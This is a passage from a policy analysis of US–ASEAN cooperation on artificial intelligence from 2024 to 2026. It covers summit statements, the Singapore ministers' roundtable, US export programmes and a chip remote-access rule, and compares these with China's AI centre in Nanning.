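The loss of the training programme with Singapore probably did the most damage to the commitments. In commitment 19, the governments promised to add AI to exchange programmes for officials and small businesses, but the administration closed this similar programme after more than a decade. The surviving work focuses more on technical standards and investment, which are useful to ASEAN but do little to help a ministry with no staff who understand AI.

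Cory describes the ASEAN-U.S. Partnership Program as the only remaining American programme focused on ASEAN. USAID launched it in March 2024, seven months before the Vientiane summit, and the White House then called it the "ASEAN USAID Partnership Program". Its name no longer includes USAID, but its five-year term is unchanged and ends on 1 March 2029. In May 2026, the ASEAN Secretariat listed AI among the programme's priorities, along with minerals, undersea cables, cloud computing, cybersecurity training, online scams and the ASEAN Single Window, a system for exchanging customs documents electronically.

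Neither the Secretariat nor Cory names any AI course, adviser or project that the programme has delivered, or gives the programme's budget. The Secretariat does give dates for cyber dialogues and transport meetings in the same paper. It calls the items on the programme's list "ongoing and future priorities" without saying which are which, so the work on AI may not have started.

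## How did the United States deal with ASEAN on AI after January 2025?

The second Trump administration kept working with ASEAN on AI but shifted the focus from safety and governance, the Biden administration's priorities, to exports and supply chains. It left the 2024 statement in place but built little on it. ASEAN's records still mention the statement. The main American initiatives of 2025 and 2026 are based on other policies, and one of them, a rule on AI chips, restricts the business of data centres in Southeast Asia.

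### From the Biden order to the export programme

President Trump revoked the Biden AI order in January 2025, but this made little difference to the wording of the 2024 statement, which cites the order only as an example. The other documents the statement relies on were still available.

The revocation did more damage inside the US government. The order had probably been the statement's basis in US policy, so an official who wanted to run a workshop on AI testing for ASEAN regulators would have needed another justification.

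The administration set out its own priorities in July 2025 with an AI Action Plan and an executive order, issued on 23 July, to promote exports of the American AI "technology stack", meaning everything a customer needs to run AI, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications. The order began the American AI Exports Program, through which the Commerce Department promotes such packages abroad. Cory points out that the plan and the programme both emphasise American "dominance" of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, put it more gently in August, when he told Asia-Pacific ministers that the goal was to help partners build "their own sovereign AI ecosystems with secure American technology".

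Some of this fits the 2024 statement. If a provincial hospital in Laos bought an American system for reading X-rays, the purchase would arguably help to "close AI divides", a goal in commitment 7. But in 2025 it was unclear what the export programme would do about the statement's other aims, such as compatible rules and protection from discrimination.

### The texts from Kuala Lumpur

Trump attended the next ASEAN–US summit, in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The leaders adopted a two-page Joint Vision Statement, in which ASEAN and the United States promised to make each other "stronger, safer, and more prosperous" (ASEAN, 2025). The statement mentions AI once, in a long list of economic subjects, between the digital economy and transport. The leaders did not mention the 2024 statement.

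| | Vientiane, October 2024 | Kuala Lumpur, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | The subject of all twenty commitments | One item in the list under "more prosperous" |
| Cybersecurity | Linked to AI | Under "safer", with no link to AI |
| Human rights | Linked to AI | Under "stronger", with no link to AI |
| Digital Economy Framework Agreement | US support for completing it | Support for ASEAN's work on it |
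| Follow-up | No one responsible | Ministers to write a "comprehensive work plan" |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the 2025 text covers the whole relationship, including landmines and marine resources. The leaders did not mention their 2023 statement on the Indo-Pacific in it either. The placement of AI is more revealing, because the drafters grouped it with critical minerals and supply chains when they could have listed it under "safer", with cybersecurity and information technology.

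In the much longer chairman's statement of the same summit, ASEAN (2025) did recall the adoption of the 2024 statement. It summarized the statement as a "shared interest in unlocking the significant potential of AI", without the words safe, secure or trustworthy. In the same paragraph, ASEAN welcomed the endorsement of a "US-led ASEAN Roadmap on AI", almost certainly the Responsible AI Roadmap, and mentioned the importance of turning the American commitment on AI into "concrete and tangible actions". USAID had paid for the Responsible AI Roadmap, and the American president at the summit had since closed the agency.

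That paragraph also shows that there had been some American contact with ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance, even if it was irregular. In it, ASEAN welcomed the engagement of the US government and the US-ASEAN Business Council "through" that group. A few weeks later, Cory called for regular American contact with the group, which suggested that there had been none.

ASEAN and the United States do not seem to have adopted a five-year plan of action for 2026–2030. That plan was the natural place to develop the 2024 commitments, since the two sides had finished the previous one a year early. In August 2026, the latest plan on ASEAN's list of key documents for the partnership was the one for 2021–2025. In its May 2026 overview, the ASEAN Secretariat included the AI statement in its history of the relationship but named no later plan. The work plan that the leaders ordered in Kuala Lumpur may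 have taken the place of a new plan of action.

### The ministers' roundtable in Singapore

The United States held its first AI roundtable with ASEAN's ministers in Singapore on 20 May 2026, alongside the Asia Tech x Singapore technology conference. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment, hosted it. ASEAN's digital ministers attended, along with its deputy secretary-general for economic affairs and senior people from American industry, according to VietnamPlus (2026), which relays a State Department statement.

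Cory had complained that a State Department official led American talks with ASEAN on digital matters while China sent a minister, and he had proposed that Kratsios or the commerce secretary lead them instead. The roundtable partly did what he wanted, since ministers took part, but they were ASEAN's, and the American host still came from the State Department.

Helberg used the meeting to explain Pax Silica, a US-led initiative with partner countries to secure supply chains for AI and semiconductors. The United States wants a network of "trusted" partners and joint investments in Southeast Asia. The next day, in a public conversation covered in GovInsider's *Greater collaboration required to realise the full potential of technology* (2026), Helberg mentioned a new "Economic Security Zone" in the Philippines, meant to secure the production of inputs for American and global supply chains. He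 also praised manufacturing in Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam, and Singapore's production of a tenth of the world's semiconductors. Protesters in Manila that November called for Pax Silica to be scrapped, according to CNA's *Trump meets regional allies in Manila ahead of China visit* (2026).

The participants in Singapore still discussed governance, but they focused on how the American AI Exports Program could help ASEAN members develop their AI policies. In 2024 the two sides had planned to do that through the roadmap and the working group. An export programme is an odd source of regulatory advice because it exists to sell American cloud services and models. A Thai official deciding whether hospitals may store patient records abroad, for example, might get sound advice from it, but she would have to check that advice against another source.

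Vietnam's minister of science and technology, Vu Hai Quan, arrived with three proposals, listed in Viet Nam's Ministry of Science and Technology's *Viet Nam proposes three priorities to advance ASEAN-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026):

- developing AI talent, so that Vietnam can gradually master the core technologies
- building "sovereign and resilient" infrastructure, including data centres, cloud services and high-performance computing
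- improving the legal framework, so that AI is safe, transparent, responsible and human-centred without obstructing innovation

The proposals on talent and law would fit easily into the 2024 statement, but the infrastructure proposal goes beyond it and conflicts with the advice Helberg gave the next day. He warned Southeast Asian countries that building complete AI systems of their own in the name of "digital sovereignty" would waste limited resources. He argued that they should instead treat American and allied platforms as common infrastructure and spend their money on local data and applications.

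Helberg is probably right about the cost, as hardly any ASEAN country could afford to develop its own advanced chips and models. But a country that rents them depends on whoever controls them, so Vietnam has good reason to want some capacity of its own. Amazon might supply part of that capacity. Its leaders told Quan on the sidelines that they were considering a very large regional data centre in Vietnam, though it would be American-owned.

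Neither VietnamPlus nor the ministry mentions the 2024 statement or reports a joint statement, a budget or a date for a second roundtable. In July the United States announced billions of dollars in new funding for ASEAN (Lozada 2026, in *Envoy*). The package included investment in AI and energy infrastructure as well as military assistance for the Philippines, so the total does not show how much was for AI. The funding has no clear link to the roundtable.

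### Manila, November 2026

Trump met ASEAN's leaders again in Manila on 17 November 2026. He landed after they had closed their own summit, and Marcos asked them to stay for a special meeting with Trump.

In Manila, Trump offered to work with ASEAN countries on "superintelligence", which he said could create jobs and advance science and medicine, according to The Star's *Trump offers to work with Asean on superintelligence* (2026). Researchers normally use that word for AI far more capable than any human, but Trump may have meant advanced AI.

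The leaders adopted ten principles for governments and companies to follow in tackling online scams, including cross-border cooperation, public engagement and transparency. Marcos called this an "immediate result" of the summit, as reported by Nuval (2026) in *Adoption of anti-scam principles key outcome of ASEAN-US Summit*. *Trump wants to make a pitch for the US in ASEAN* (See, 2026) called it a "relatively low-priority agreement" that did not address the region's most pressing concerns about AI or the economy. That understates the problem of scams, which cost Asia $136.5 billion in a year by an industry estimate that Nuval cites. Scams and AI had both been on the ASEAN–US list of digital priorities since February 2024, but the leaders reached a joint agreement only on scams.

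Marcos said they had also adopted "a comprehensive work plan", but it is unclear from his remark whether the plan covers AI. It may be the plan the leaders told their ministers to write, since they had used the same phrase in Kuala Lumpur, but it may equally be a plan for fighting scams.

Most of the American news on AI that day came from outside the meeting with ASEAN. Trump also attended a summit of the Quad (the United States, Australia, India and Japan). He said the Quad would launch an AI accelerator and spend more than $85 million on access to "trusted" AI across the Indo-Pacific. Some of that may reach Southeast Asia, but no ASEAN country belongs to the group. Two days later the White House published a list of deals with Southeast Asian countries worth $17 billion. According to CNA's *Trump unveils US$17 billion of Southeast Asia deals for US firms* (2026), the list included support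 for AI development programmes in Malaysia and Brunei, but $12 billion of the total was a sale of Boeing aircraft to Philippine Airlines.

Wong (2026) argues in *Trump turns brief Manila stop into pre-Shenzhen leverage haul* that Trump used the stop to collect agreements with single countries and small groups before meeting the Chinese and Russian presidents in Shenzhen, and had little interest in building consensus with ASEAN as a whole. The day before Trump arrived, Lin and Arugay (2026) warned in *Trump returns to Manila* that American standing in the region would suffer if he put bilateral interests ahead of ASEAN's forums. This matters for the 2024 statement because the governments extended its cooperation to all ASEAN members, and a programme for one member, such as Brunei, does nothing for another, such as Cambodia.

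### The rule on remote access to chips

The day before Trump arrived, the US government issued a rule to curb Chinese companies' remote use of AI servers in five countries, reportedly including Singapore and three others in Southeast Asia. It was the measure with the most direct effect on AI in the region, and the United States introduced it without ASEAN.

The rule closes a gap in the older US export controls, which restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese developer could get round these controls by renting chips in, say, a Singaporean data centre and training its model there over the internet, because the chips never entered China.

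A data centre owner in one of the five countries may therefore have to choose between its Chinese customers and the best American chips. The new curbs could also complicate the trade truce between Washington and Beijing, according to The Business Times' *Trump meets regional allies in Manila ahead of China visit* (2026).

The rule does not conflict with the 2024 statement, in which the leaders made technology transfer voluntary and did not mention chips. A year before the rule, Cory wrote that ASEAN's governments were waiting to see how the Trump administration would balance its wish to export AI with its wish to control it. The rule shows that the administration is doing both. An American official can offer a Singaporean company a full set of American AI technology one month and limit whom the company may serve with it the next.

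### Did China offer projects while the United States offered principles?

Cory contrasts an American "normative" model with a Chinese "applied" one. He classes the 2024 statement, the ASEAN–US digital work plan and the cyber dialogues as normative, though he acknowledges that all three built goodwill.

Cory's main evidence is the China–ASEAN AI centre in Nanning, the capital of Guangxi, a Chinese region on the border with Vietnam. The centre had at least 65 signed projects and had collected over 450 possible uses of AI in fields such as health care, transport and farming. These numbers come from a September 2025 page on the website of the Guangxi government, which has an interest in making its own centre look active. Only 16 of the projects had ASEAN partners, so about three-quarters of them may have been largely Chinese business. The twelve land cables that Cory says link Guangxi with ASEAN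 countries are better evidence, because it is harder to exaggerate whether a cable carries data.

By 2026, American officials had come to agree with much of his diagnosis. In Singapore, Helberg described a "product-centric" foreign policy, which means giving partners products they can use instead of announcements about cooperation. He favored this because governments can measure whether products are adopted, and he hoped the data would show movement within a year. That year ends in May 2027, so it is too early to call the policy a failure. So far, the record with ASEAN as a group consists of a roundtable, an offer and ten more principles, which cover scams. The more tangible commitments went to individual countries and the Quad.

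China's latest step also looks much like an announcement. On 16 November 2026, a day before Trump landed, Premier Li Qiang told ASEAN's leaders in Manila that China was ready to make a 2027 "Year of AI cooperation" a success. He also offered "AI plus" cooperation, a Chinese term for applying AI across the economy. Xinhua's short bulletin, *Chinese premier pledges stronger AI cooperation with ASEAN* (2026), gives no projects, money or targets. But China already has a centre, cables and training schemes it can use for the year, and it made its offer to the whole of ASEAN.

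On balance, Cory's contrast still holds for dealings with ASEAN as a bloc, though China's side of it may be weaker than his figures make it look. The contrast is less accurate for the region as a whole because, as Cory acknowledges, American companies already supply much of its cloud computing and AI.

Neither power made AI safety its main theme in Manila. Japan came closer through a new partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026). That partnership is closer to the Vientiane statement, at least in subject, than anything the United States proposed to ASEAN in 2026.

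### Keeping access to both

ASEAN's governments would rather not choose between American and Chinese technology. Cory traces this to their practice of spreading trade partnerships among the United States, China, Japan, the European Union and others. He argued that the American package would suit ASEAN only if it were "more of a buffet" with local dishes than a set menu. In Singapore, Helberg described a mixture of the two, with local choice in applications on top of an American and allied base.

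Joanne Lin, a senior fellow at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told See that she did not expect ASEAN countries to face an outright choice. But she thought "the space for maintaining technological neutrality is becoming increasingly constrained", because chips, computing infrastructure, cloud services and applications depend on one another. For example, under the chip rule, a data centre that uses American chips can serve both American and Chinese customers only on terms set by the US government.

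Two other analysts told See that governments had reason to be cautious about American promises in particular. Kevin Chen of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, also in Singapore, expected a "more guarded approach" because the Democrats had just won both houses of Congress and might obstruct Trump's foreign policy or distract from it. Tang Siew Mun, an independent researcher, thought that leaders would be wary of a president who could still do so much by executive order.

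Lin and Arugay expect that the new Democratic Congress could push for tighter controls on AI chip exports to China, which would also affect Southeast Asia's data centres.
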